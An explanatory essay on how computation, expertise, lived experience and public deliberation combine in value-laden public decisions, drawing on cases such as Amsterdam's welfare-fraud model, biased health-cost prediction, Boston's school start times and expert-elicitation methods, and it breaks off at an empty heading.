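# Combining machine analysis, expertise, lived experience and public deliberation in high-stakes decisions

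## Why calculation alone cannot settle some public decisions

A value-laden decision is one that facts alone cannot settle, because people who agree on every fact can still rank the possible outcomes differently. Governments regularly make such decisions, including which patient receives a donated kidney, where to put a waste incinerator, and how fast companies may develop artificial intelligence. They still need accurate facts, because a government that gets them wrong will usually decide badly.

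A decision like this can draw on four sources of judgement: computation (statistical models, optimisers and AI systems), expert knowledge, lived experience and public deliberation. Lived experience is the knowledge a person has from being subject to the condition, service or rule at issue. In public deliberation, a group of citizens learns about an issue, discusses it and reports its view. A public institution then has to decide. It is an open question whether combining the four sources helps, how to combine them if it does, and what the institution must add.

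### A city considers scoring welfare applicants

In 2021 Amsterdam began trying to detect welfare fraud with software. The city trained a model called Smart Check on historical data to pick out applications for social assistance that probably needed a closer look, according to its entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register. The model used 15 data points as inputs, and an enforcement department employee checked the applications it picked out. The city found biased results in testing and revised the model. When it tried the new version on real applications, some biases remained, including one against women, and it dropped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of a joint investigation by three news organisations. Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, present this as the failure of a city that had hoped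 to end a decade-long run of discriminatory algorithms.

Some of the questions Amsterdam needed to answer were factual: how many applications contain errors, how often the model flags a correct one, whether it does so more often for women, and whether investigators find more errors with the score than without it.

Other questions remain even when the figures are known, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applications contain a serious error. With a strict threshold, the model flags 100 applications and catches 30 of the 50 errors, so 70 people face a needless investigation. With a looser threshold, it flags 200 and catches 40, so 160 people face one. The looser threshold therefore catches 10 more errors and puts 90 more blameless people under investigation. A good pilot can establish these figures, but not whether that trade-off is justified or whether the answer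 changes if most of the 90 are single mothers. A resident might also reject the whole scheme at any error rate because they believe a city should not treat people who ask for help as suspects.

Value judgements also enter the technical work, which blurs the line between facts and values. The fullest treatment of this problem is probably *Understanding Risk* (1996), a US National Research Council committee report edited by Stern and Fineberg. Its second chapter, *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, uses American coal mining as an illustration. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per million tons of coal fell considerably, while deaths per thousand miners rose slightly. Both measures are correct, but a government that needs a given amount of coal has reason to look at the first, and a union leader at the second. Even a simple count of deaths involves a value judgement, because it treats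 the death of a motorcyclist and the death of the pedestrian he hit as equal losses.

### Wicked problems

Rittel and Webber gave the best-known version of the general argument in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They claimed that the search for a scientific basis for social policy was "bound to fail" because science had developed to deal with "tame" problems, whereas social problems are "wicked". A chess puzzle is tame because everybody agrees on what counts as checkmate, and a solver who finds it can stop.

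The first of Rittel and Webber's ten properties of wicked problems is that they have no definitive formulation. The Nautilus Institute's *Ten Criteria for Wicked Problems* reproduces their reason: "The information needed to understand the problem depends upon one's idea for solving it." An Amsterdam official who thinks the problem is fraud will want records of past fraud. A colleague who suspects that the form confuses people will want to know which questions applicants get wrong. Someone who worries about eligible people who never apply needs data on residents who appear in no application file. So the city cannot neutrally collect the facts before asking what the problem is.

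There is also no rule for when the analysis is complete. An analyst can always test one more model or correct for one more group, so the work ends when the deadline arrives or the budget runs out. Solutions can be judged better or worse, but not true or false. No test of them is immediate or final, because a scheme that saves money in its first year may be frightening people away from claiming benefits in its fifth.

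Critics have complained that several of the ten properties overlap, and the Nautilus Institute's commentary calls even the first of them treatable. A larger difficulty is the scope of the conclusion. Rittel and Webber denied that a social problem can have an optimal solution "unless severe qualifications are imposed first", which leaves room for optimal solutions once those qualifications are in place. In the welfare case, a computer can quickly find the best threshold once somebody has decided what counts as a cost and how heavily to weigh it, but those decisions are hard to settle by calculation.

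Many public decisions do not raise this problem. The National Research Council's committee observed that airline safety, car safety and earthquake engineering had improved for decades with the public's trust, though few citizens understood the technology. The committee considered the hard cases, in which people fight over fairness, consent or basic goals, to be few but usually important.

### What each source can supply

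A model can apply one rule consistently and work out the consequences of each option across more cases than an office could read. *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, by the National Research Council, explains that analysts can calculate which option leads to the fewest deaths, the fewest lost workdays or the least cost, but not how much each of these should count. One of its examples compares a 30 percent lifetime cancer risk to one person with a 15 percent risk to each of two people. The expected number of cancers is 0.3 either way (1 × 0.30 and 2 × 0.15), so a calculation of expected harm ranks the two cases as equal, and anyone who thinks it worse to concentrate the risk on one person needs a reason from outside the calculation. The National Research Council also noted that there is no valid way to quantify some important elements of risk, and an analyst who leaves such an element out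 in effect gives it a weight of zero.

Experts bring methods, knowledge of the subject and practice in making sense of new situations, but they have no special authority to decide which goals to pursue. The way they frame a question can also bias a study before they measure anything. In the committee's example, studies of drunk driving that concentrate on drivers draw attention away from the design of cars and roads. The standard null hypothesis has a similar effect because it treats an activity as safe until someone proves otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it.

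People who live with a hazard or a rule know how it works in practice. Analysts who estimate farm workers' exposure to pesticides may assume that growers follow the regulations and that workers wear protective gear, but the workers know that large numbers of migrant workers do not regularly protect themselves. However, they cannot tell from experience how many cancers will follow in twenty years, because slow and invisible harms can be detected only with technical methods. They also have a stake in the outcome.

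Public deliberation can help people form considered views on a trade-off after hearing the evidence and one another, but it does not generate the evidence. It may not produce agreement either. The National Research Council's *Deliberation* warned that discussion can leave the parties as far apart as before or harden their positions.

The institution that makes the decision, such as a city council or a regulator, differs from all four sources of advice because it has legal powers, a budget and a deadline. It must act even when those sources contradict each other, and it answers for the result to courts and voters, including the people who lost. It needs legitimacy from them, meaning that they have good reason to accept a decision as binding even when it goes against them. Good advice helps, but advisers cannot make a decision legitimate just by being right.

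### The analytic-deliberative process

The sponsors of *Understanding Risk*, mostly federal agencies, wanted to know how to translate finished risk assessments into a form that officials and the public could use. This fitted an older model, from a 1983 Council report, in which scientists assess a risk and summarise it, and officials then weigh the summary against everything else. *Understanding Risk* concluded that translation was often not the problem. In 1994 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) completed a $6 million reassessment of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, which drew on an estimated $1 billion of research and still left the science unresolved. Even an agreed figure for dioxin and cancer would have covered only part of what a town needs to know before it accepts a waste incinerator. *Understanding Risk* describes this as the difference between getting the science right and "getting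 the right science".

The committee's alternative was the analytic-deliberative process, in which technical analysis and discussion among officials, experts and affected people repeatedly inform each other. Analysis here means rigorous, replicable methods for answering factual questions. In deliberation, people confer, weigh evidence, negotiate and try to persuade one another. The committee wanted both at every step, rather than analysis first and deliberation only when it is time to choose. The National Research Council's *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation* illustrates this approach with real cases.

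The first step is to formulate the problem. In 1992 and 1993 the EPA brought the interested parties together to negotiate a rule on drinking water. Chlorine kills germs but also reacts with organic matter to form by-products that cause cancer, and the agency had framed the problem as a trade-off between the two risks. Some negotiators disputed this framing, arguing that most of the trade-off would disappear if suppliers removed the organic matter before adding chlorine. The group called in 23 experts, whose data suggested that protecting the water source would help but would not be enough. The negotiators never agreed on one formulation, but they did agree on criteria for an acceptable answer, including health, affordability and the needs of vulnerable groups. They ended by proposing both a limit on by-products and a prevention rule, which nobody had expected at the start.

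Designing the process means deciding who takes part, in what role, and how the group will use analysis. Exposure studies can identify people who do not know that a hazard affects them, but people have to decide through discussion how many seats each group gets and who speaks for future generations. California's environmental agency got this wrong at first when it set out to rank the state's environmental risks. It assigned technical and social questions to separate committees that would meet with each other only near the end. Participants objected that the technical committees would overlook how unequally the risks fell. The agency then redesigned the process, and more analysis of social equity followed.

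The next step is to choose which options and outcomes to study. When the Florida Power Corporation looked for a power-plant site in 1989, consultants reduced a search area covering all of Florida and parts of two other states to 172 candidates. Company staff and an outside advisory group of community leaders, environmentalists and business people then set further criteria and weights. After seeing the advisory group's weights, the staff moved their own closer to them. Over several rounds, the list shrank to 61 sites, then 21, then 6, and finally to one preferred site and two alternates.

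The committee claimed that deliberation improves the analysis itself, as well as making it more welcome, even in information gathering, which might seem to need only specialists. In Florida, the advisory group proposed a criterion that the company's experts had not listed: the plant should be near already damaged land, to spare pristine areas. The consultants rated every site on this criterion, and it strongly influenced the result.

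Sheep farming in Cumbria, in north-west England, shows how scientific advice can fail when it leaves out local knowledge. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, British scientists told farmers that radioactive caesium would soon become locked in the soil and that restrictions on their lambs would last a few weeks. That was true of the clay soils of southern England, but in Cumbria's acidic, organic soils the grass kept taking up caesium, and the problem lasted much longer. Officials also told farmers to keep lambs out of the valleys, though the fields had no fences, and to apply for permission five days before a sale, though farmers had to respond to changing markets and weather. A soil scientist with local samples could have caught the first mistake without asking farmers, but it is harder to imagine anyone catching the other two without visiting the farms or talking to the people who worked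 them.

One model for drawing findings together for the people who must use them, tried by the sociologist Ortwin Renn and colleagues in Western Europe, gives each step to a different group. Interest groups list the values and outcomes at stake. Experts estimate how each option would affect each outcome, in structured rounds of individual answers and discussion. Panels of citizens, often random samples of those affected, then watch recorded testimony from experts who disagree, question the experts and make recommendations. Nobody tries to produce a single authoritative summary, and the panels seem to manage without one.

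The steps feed back into one another. The drinking-water negotiators found they knew too little about untreated water in different regions, so they made their limits provisional, proposed that large suppliers collect the missing data, and planned to reconsider the limits a few years later. Someone must still end each round, and the committee gave that job to the responsible agency. It advised agencies to get participants to agree to deadlines and voting rules beforehand.

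### Cost, delay and being ignored

The National Research Council's *Implementing the New Approach* acknowledged practical objections to its own approach. Wider analysis costs money. Including laypeople in technical discussions may cause confusion or let other concerns intrude on scientific questions. A party that gains from delay can always ask for one more study. The committee replied that narrow processes are also expensive, but later, when excluded groups go to court over the technical details of an analysis that never addressed their concerns. That is plausible for disputes such as the one over the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site in Nevada, where billions of dollars of study left most Nevadans unconvinced. But the committee based this judgement on experience and did not compare total costs. It also conceded that there was little systematic knowledge of what works and that many of its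 own examples had not been carefully evaluated.

A better answer to the cost objection is that most decisions don't need such elaborate deliberation. For routine matters such as small discharge permits, the committee suggested that an agency deliberate broadly once about the procedure, then apply it quickly, with a right of appeal and periodic review. Similarly, a city cannot convene a panel for each welfare application, but it can convene one to consider whether to score applications and what the score may take into account.

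The National Research Council's *Principles for Risk Characterization* put the burden of justification on those who would restrict participation. But Robin Gregory later argued in *The Troubling Logic of Inclusivity in Environmental Consultations* that the emphasis on including everyone often leaves officials with long, unsorted lists of concerns, so that they cannot listen carefully and citizens have little influence on the choice. In the Florida case, the advisory group had to turn its concerns into weighted criteria, which suggests a partial remedy.

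Elected officials can reject or override the results of even a well-run process. California's governor rejected the risk project's proposals almost immediately. In the drinking-water case, the only significant party that had stayed out of the negotiation persuaded the US Senate to pass amendments overriding parts of the deal.

### Five roles for a machine

Software can play five roles in such a process, and people who argue about "using AI" in government often have different roles in mind. It informs when it produces an estimate or forecast and people do the rest. It recommends when it ranks options or singles out cases and a person with authority chooses whether to follow the recommendation. It mediates when it summarises a discussion or drafts statements meant to express a group's common ground. It represents when it argues or votes for a particular person. It decides when its output takes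 effect without anyone ruling on the case.

Smart Check made recommendations by flagging applications, which an employee then investigated. The software's role depends more on the procedure around it than on its code. If Amsterdam had used the same score to withhold payments automatically, the software would have been making the decisions. It would only have provided information if the city had used just the yearly totals, to plan its staffing. A recommendation can also start to function as a decision when staff have ten minutes per file and a supervisor asks them why they departed from the score.

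Where value judgements enter depends on the machine's role. When a machine informs a decision, they lie mostly in the choice of what to measure, as with the deaths in coal mines. When it recommends an option, they lie in the threshold or weights it uses. When it mediates a discussion, they lie in which remarks its summary leaves out, and when it represents an absent person, they lie in a guess about what that person would want. When it decides, people have made all the value judgements in advance, for cases they have not seen, and an official still has to answer the applicant whose claim the machine refused.

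## How optimisation goes wrong when values are disputed

An optimiser is software that searches a set of options for the one with the best score, and the objective function is the formula for that score. In general form, the task is to choose an option x from a set X so that f(x) is as high as possible, while x satisfies certain constraints. In public decisions, f is often a weighted sum:

f(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x)

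For a school district that wants a new timetable, v₁(x) could be the number of teenagers who start at 8:00 or later, and v₂(x) the dollars the district saves on buses. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each counts relative to the other. One constraint could be that no school starts before 7:00.

Every part of this formula contains a value judgement. A district that leaves out parents' working hours gives them a weight of zero. The weights set an exchange rate between goals. With w₁ = 500 and w₂ = 1, the district would give up one teenager's later start for any saving above $500. A constraint gives a concern absolute priority, so if it forbids a 6:55 start, no saving can justify one. The district also has to decide whose gains and losses to add up (only pupils', or also parents', teachers' and bus drivers') and which options to consider. If it rules out buying more buses, the search cannot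 show that a few more would have solved the problem.

Once people have settled these points, a computer can search the options far more thoroughly than a committee could. But if the formula overrates some options, a more thorough search is more likely to pick one of them, because the optimiser selects for high scores.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose a council compares ten job-training schemes, all with a true value of 0. Analysts evaluate each scheme separately, and their estimates are unbiased, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The council funds the scheme with the highest estimate, which is about 1.54 on average, so it expects a benefit that doesn't exist. This error grows with the number of schemes compared, from an average of 0.85 with three schemes to 2.51 with a hundred.

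*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis and noted that other processes based on optimisation work similarly. The effect is weaker when one option is clearly better than the rest. The correction to that paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gave figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73 percent of the time, and its true value is on average 0.54 standard deviations below its estimate. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error.) At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98 percent and 0.07.

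When the options are nearly equal, picking the wrong one does little harm. The winning option's inflated estimate does harm when a council compares that option with something whose value it already knows well, such as the current system. The comparison is then biased towards change, even if every analyst has worked honestly.

The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average for options of its kind, and to shrink noisy estimates more. Suppose the true values of such schemes have mean m and variance τ², and the error in an estimate V has variance σ². If both follow normal distributions, the best guess at the scheme's true value is

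m + k(V − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

In the council's case, every scheme has a true value of 0, so τ² and k are 0 and every estimate shrinks to 0. If the true values did differ, with τ² = σ² = 1, k would be ½. The highest of ten estimates would average about 2.18 and that scheme's true value would average about 1.09, so halving the estimate would remove the expected disappointment.

Shrinking can also change which option ranks first. Suppose m = 0 and τ² = 1. A novel scheme has an estimate of 3 from one small pilot, with an error variance of 4. A familiar scheme has an estimate of 2 from years of records, with an error variance of 0.25. The novel scheme's estimate shrinks to 0.6 and the familiar scheme's to 1.6.

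The difficulty is finding m and τ². Hierarchical Bayesian analysis estimates them from the whole set of options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions a paper with a similar solution that its author co-wrote a year after Smith and Winkler's. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies shrinkage to A/B tests, the randomised trials companies use to compare versions of a product. These trials are numerous and similar to one another. A city has fewer precedents, so someone must decide which past schemes resemble the new one, and supporters of a bold proposal will tend to argue that none do.

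The same problem arises when a city chooses between versions of a model. If it keeps the version with the least measured bias, it should expect more bias on live cases than in testing. Amsterdam's welfare model still showed biases on real applications after the city had revised it (Guo and Geiger, 2025). This is consistent with the problem, although other causes could produce the same result. The case is also a useful example of how to avoid over-trust, because the city might have put the revised model into regular use if it had relied on its tests alone.

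Shrinking corrects only for random error, however. If every estimate leaves out the same cost, the average leaves it out too.

### When a measure replaces the goal

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) cites Manheim and Garrabrant, who separate four mechanisms behind the law. A benefits office that rewards fast processing could be affected by all four. Its fastest month may be partly due to luck, which is the optimiser's curse again. Moderate speed may be a sign of good organisation, but extreme speed means that nobody is reading the files. If other offices are both fast and accurate because they are well staffed, ordering an understaffed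 office to hurry will not make it accurate. Staff may also turn away applicants with complicated cases to protect their figures.

A proxy can also do damage when nobody games it. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors, and use commercial software to find those patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to score patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

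The programme was for patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, so a check of their accuracy would have found little wrong. Yet among patients at the 97th percentile of predicted cost, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach even for people with insurance, and that discrimination and distrust of doctors may also reduce its use. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold for automatic selection with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. This raised the Black share of automatically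 selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each predicted. The table shows what share of each total came from the highest-scoring 3 percent of patients, and what share of those patients were Black. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
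|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, but none did badly on the others. The choice of outcome had a much larger effect on which patients were selected, nearly doubling the share who were Black. More data cannot settle which outcome to predict, because that depends on the programme's purpose. A programme meant to save money has a reason to predict costs of some kind, and one meant to help the sickest patients has a reason to predict illness.

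Doctors' review corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. In simulations that selected among patients with similar scores, the share was 18.3 percent when selection was random and 26.9 percent when those with the worst predicted health were chosen. By this measure, the doctors closed about a tenth of the gap between the two simulated results. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong, may be part of the reason. But the simulations could not include everything that affected enrolment, such as patients' own choices.

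The error was fairly easy to fix once found. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced future cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores fell by 84 percent, from 48,772 to 7,758. Developers may be able to catch such errors earlier with a tool called AEquity. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that AEquity could identify the less biased outcome from a sample of 1,024 patients, though someone still has to think of the alternative outcomes and collect data on them.

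### Goals missing from the formula

Even if every term in a formula measures the right thing, the formula may leave out other things that people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled this problem mathematically. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that covers only J of them (J < L). The person's utility, U, rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and a resource constraint limits how much of everything the world can contain at once. The machine keeps changing the world to raise its objective as far as it can.

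"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that ranks posts for users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designer's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, because the other two are hard to measure.

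Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total utility of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, total utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. But the system's objective counts only revenue and engagement, so it stands at 10 and can still rise. The system therefore continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are at 0. The objective has then risen from 2 to about 14.1, while total utility has fallen to about 14.1, below its starting value of 16.

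In this version the loss stops there, because diversity and well-being cannot fall below 0. The paper's main theorem concerns unlimited losses and requires two conditions. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded.) This is usually because of diminishing returns, as each further gain in revenue matters less and requires giving up more of other goods. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. When both hold, for any level u, however bad, a machine that fully optimises an incomplete objective will eventually bring utility down to u or below. This is true for every optimisation method and every choice of J attributes.

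Few public decisions meet all these conditions. The theorem is about endless optimisation, but a district may set its timetable once and leave it alone. Laws on safety or working hours also stop some omitted goods from falling far. The theorem is therefore better evidence about a fixed formula that an agency applies every year than about a single decision. The theorem also assumes one person with one utility function. In a public dispute, the missing attribute may matter little to most people and a great deal to a few, so average satisfaction could rise while the few lose what they care about most.

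The paper also analyses remedies. If the machine must hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain in the objective is a real gain, but this is hard to arrange because somebody has to know what the objective leaves out. Alternatively, people can revise the objective at regular intervals. This guarantees improvement if the objective always covers the attributes that currently matter most at the margin, the machine does not waste resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. If the machine may waste resources, the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among several that propose limiting how strongly a system optimises to reduce the risk from a badly specified objective.

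This gives some theoretical support for the repeated rounds of the analytic-deliberative process. A single consultation before the computation starts does not meet the theorem's requirements, because the concerns that matter most can change as results come in.

### Boston's school start times

In 2017 Boston Public Schools tried to set its start times by computer. Like most American districts, it staggers them so that one bus can serve several schools in a morning, which ties the schools' timetables together. For example, one bus might serve a high school at 7:30, a middle school at 8:30 and an elementary school at 9:30. If the high school moves later, another school has to take the 7:30 slot or the district has to pay for another bus. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) argues that the problem is so intricate that districts fall back on improvised solutions,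 which can be expensive, unfair and even bad for students' health.

Boston brought in these researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to work on bus routes and school start times. The plan mainly aimed to let high school students sleep longer, because research links sleep to better brain function and higher test scores. GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017) explains that the district also wanted to control transport costs, and that it met both aims by starting elementary schools earlier. Superintendent Tommy Chang's letter to families, in WHDH's *Boston Public Schools announce they will not change school start times*, also mentions priority for the most medically fragile students.

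Boston's plan would raise the share of students in grades 7 to 12 who started at 8:00 or later from 27 percent to more than 94 percent, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Officials also expected to save money and spend it in classrooms, but they did not say how much (*5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered*, 2017).

To achieve this, the plan changed the hours of 105 of the city's 125 schools. Some elementary schools would start as early as 7:15, and younger children would finish earlier, leaving parents to pay for more after-school care. The district released the times in early December, and by 11 December more than 5,300 people had signed a petition against them (adamg, 2017, *Angry elementary-school parents to descend on School Committee meeting en masse*). Hundreds of parents filled a School Committee meeting that week. One told the committee, "Your algorithm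 does not value our kids," according to a news report collected by QUEST, a Boston parents' group. The group's site also carried a statement calling the decision racially inequitable and likely to harm families of color.

By 15 December Chang was reconsidering the plan, and on 22 December he withdrew it. Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018) quotes him as saying that the changes "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". This suggests that the district had given disruption too little weight, or none. A family that has arranged its jobs and childcare around an 8:30 start loses something when the school moves to 7:15, even if it would have been content with 7:15 from the beginning. A formula that scores the new timetable without comparing it with the old one does not count that loss.

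The district's consultations had reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff through 17 community meetings and other outreach. But The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) argues that the district never properly explained during them how the changes would affect students' schedules, or let families try out the model. Families then had nine months to adapt. People can agree at a meeting that teenagers need more sleep and still object when they learn which children will have to get up earlier to make it possible.

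Including a term for disruption would have let officials see how much of the teenagers' gain would remain if, for example, no school's start time moved by more than 30 minutes. The conflict would still have existed, because parents within every school had opposing preferences, according to an earlier district survey. Unless the district was willing to pay for more buses, helping one age group would put pressure on another, and someone had to decide how much pressure was acceptable.

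### The case for an explicit objective

Some observers thought it was wrong to blame the algorithm. QUEST's *Don’t blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked* (2017) links to a *Boston Globe* opinion piece of the same title, and asks whether the city was sacrificing families' needs to save money and why people were blaming algorithms for political decisions. Officials chose the aims and the budget, and the software searched for a timetable to fit them. The computed plan made that choice visible because anyone could look up how it would change each school's hours.

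The old timetable also disadvantaged some students. The MIT researchers found that low-income high school students in Boston were more likely than wealthier ones to have early starts. More broadly, they found that bus systems become less efficient as enrolment shifts, and often come to favour wealthier areas (Education Week, 2019). When Chang withdrew the plan, the old start times and their inequalities remained, and no official had to defend them at an angry meeting. Dimitris Bertsimas, one of the MIT researchers, later said that "when your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture" (K-12 Dive).

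But his remark does not address the complaint about racial equity. A plan can spread early starts more fairly among teenagers and still put a heavy burden on parents of young children who cannot change their shifts or afford after-school care. To know whether its plan was fairer overall, the district would have needed to compare both effects by income and race and decide how to weigh them.

An explicit objective at least makes such a comparison possible, because analysts can change a weight, run the computation again and see who gains and who loses. They cannot do this with a committee's unwritten judgement. The researchers who studied the health-care software had its inputs, predictions and objective function, as well as data on the patients' later health, so they could trace the bias to a single choice and test a replacement. Such access is rare, since most algorithms used on a large scale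 are proprietary and outside researchers usually have to guess how they work.

Boston kept the routing half of the project. INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* describes the result as the largest reduction of the bus fleet in the district's history, and reports that the district had used the algorithm two years in a row. The software also let officials estimate the transport costs of other policies, such as moving a school or changing who may ride the bus. Improving routes without changing school hours disrupts far fewer families, which is probably why this half met less resistance. The same research team worked with the same district on both halves, but only the start times required the city to choose between teenagers' sleep and the daily routines of families with younger children.

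## Combining expert judgement with machine predictions

Using an objective function requires estimates, and for many public decisions nobody has the data to calculate them. No record shows how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea, or how many people a drug-resistant infection will kill ten years from now. An agency can ask experts, run a model or do both, but it then has to combine several conflicting answers into one. Researchers began studying how to combine experts' estimates decades before machine learning was widely used.

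### The Delphi method

Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. In an early exercise, they asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote that the method aimed to obtain the most reliable consensus from a group of experts.

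The version in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) has four rounds of questionnaires. Suppose a city wants to know how many residents qualify for social assistance but never apply. Nine experts answer separately: 400, 700, 900, 1,000, 1,200, 1,500, 2,000, 3,000 and 9,000. The organisers report the median, 1,200, and the range of roughly the middle half of the answers, 900 to 2,000, without revealing who said what. Everyone answers again, and the organisers ask those outside the range to defend their figure or change it. The expert who said 9,000 might explain that city records leave out people with no fixed address. The others see this argument in the next round and can revise their figures. The median of the final answers becomes the group's estimate.

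Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, explained the design as a response to the faults of meetings, where the person who talks most has the most influence and members feel pressure to conform. The median also has a simple mathematical advantage, because it is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers. (The Condorcet jury theorem makes a related point about majority votes.)

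Dalkey's team tested Delphi on students, using questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. In one experiment, questionnaire groups beat face-to-face groups on 13 of 20 questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another, showing members the group's median answer improved 8 of 20 group answers and worsened 4, and a discussion afterwards improved 9 and worsened 8. Discussion therefore showed no advantage over a simple statistical summary, but the gains from Delphi were modest. Groups whose answers were more spread out made larger errors. The errors were also larger than chance alone would produce, which suggests that members shared some mistakes. Feedback cannot remove a shared mistake, and the group may look more certain than it should as its answers converge.

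RAND also published a severe critique of the method. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) argued that nobody should use Delphi until experiments had established its principles, methods and applications.

### Weighting experts by their record

Delphi's median counts every expert equally. Dalkey's students rated their own competence, but those who rated themselves highly were no more accurate as a group than all the students together. Roger Cooke's "classical model" is based on the idea that a test might identify the better experts even if self-assessment cannot. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) sets out the model in detail.

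The analyst writes two sets of questions. Target questions are the ones the agency needs answered. Calibration questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For every question, each expert gives a median and a 90 percent range, with, in their judgement, a 5 percent chance that the true value is below the range and a 5 percent chance that it is above.

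Each expert then receives two scores based on the calibration questions. Statistical accuracy measures how well the expert's stated probabilities match the results. With ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect one true answer to fall outside the 90 percent range. Such an expert would have three or more misses about 7 percent of the time and five or more about 0.2 percent of the time, so the accuracy score is 0.07 for three misses and 0.002 for five. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert who puts a proportion between 0.05 and 0.10 scores higher than one who puts it between 0.03 and 0.90.

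The analyst multiplies each expert's accuracy and information scores, gives zero weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff, and weights the rest in proportion to the product. Suppose three experts have accuracy scores of 0.4, 0.07 and 0.002 and information scores of 1, 1.5 and 3. Their products are 0.4, 0.105 and 0.006. If all three pass the cutoff, they receive about 78, 21 and 1 percent of the weight. The third expert gave the narrowest ranges but gained almost nothing from them, because accuracy scores vary far more between experts than information scores do. Finally, the analyst scores the weighted combination on the same calibration questions, usually alongside an equally weighted one.

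Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, reviewed 49 studies that used this model, with 516 experts on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. Only 133 of the experts scored above the conventional 5 percent threshold for accuracy, a poor result for people agencies had picked for their expertise, but most studies had at least one expert who passed. To test the weights on new questions, the researchers set them using 80 percent of each study's calibration questions and scored them on the rest. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. They were slightly worse on accuracy alone (a mean of 0.43 against 0.54) but gave narrower ranges.

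This is fairly strong evidence, though it comes from the method's inventor and his colleagues, and it is based on calibration questions rather than the targets. Individual weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, eight experts received some weight in at least one split of the questions, and seven of them received all of the weight in some splits and none in others. The evidence therefore supports the procedure more than it supports any one set of weights. Hanea and Nane also call the procedure "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, and Colson and Cooke add that predictive expertise may not exist for outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour.

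An agency could score a machine the same way, by asking it for ranges on the calibration questions. The agency would need questions whose answers were not in the machine's training data, because otherwise a high score might only show that the machine had memorised the answers.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

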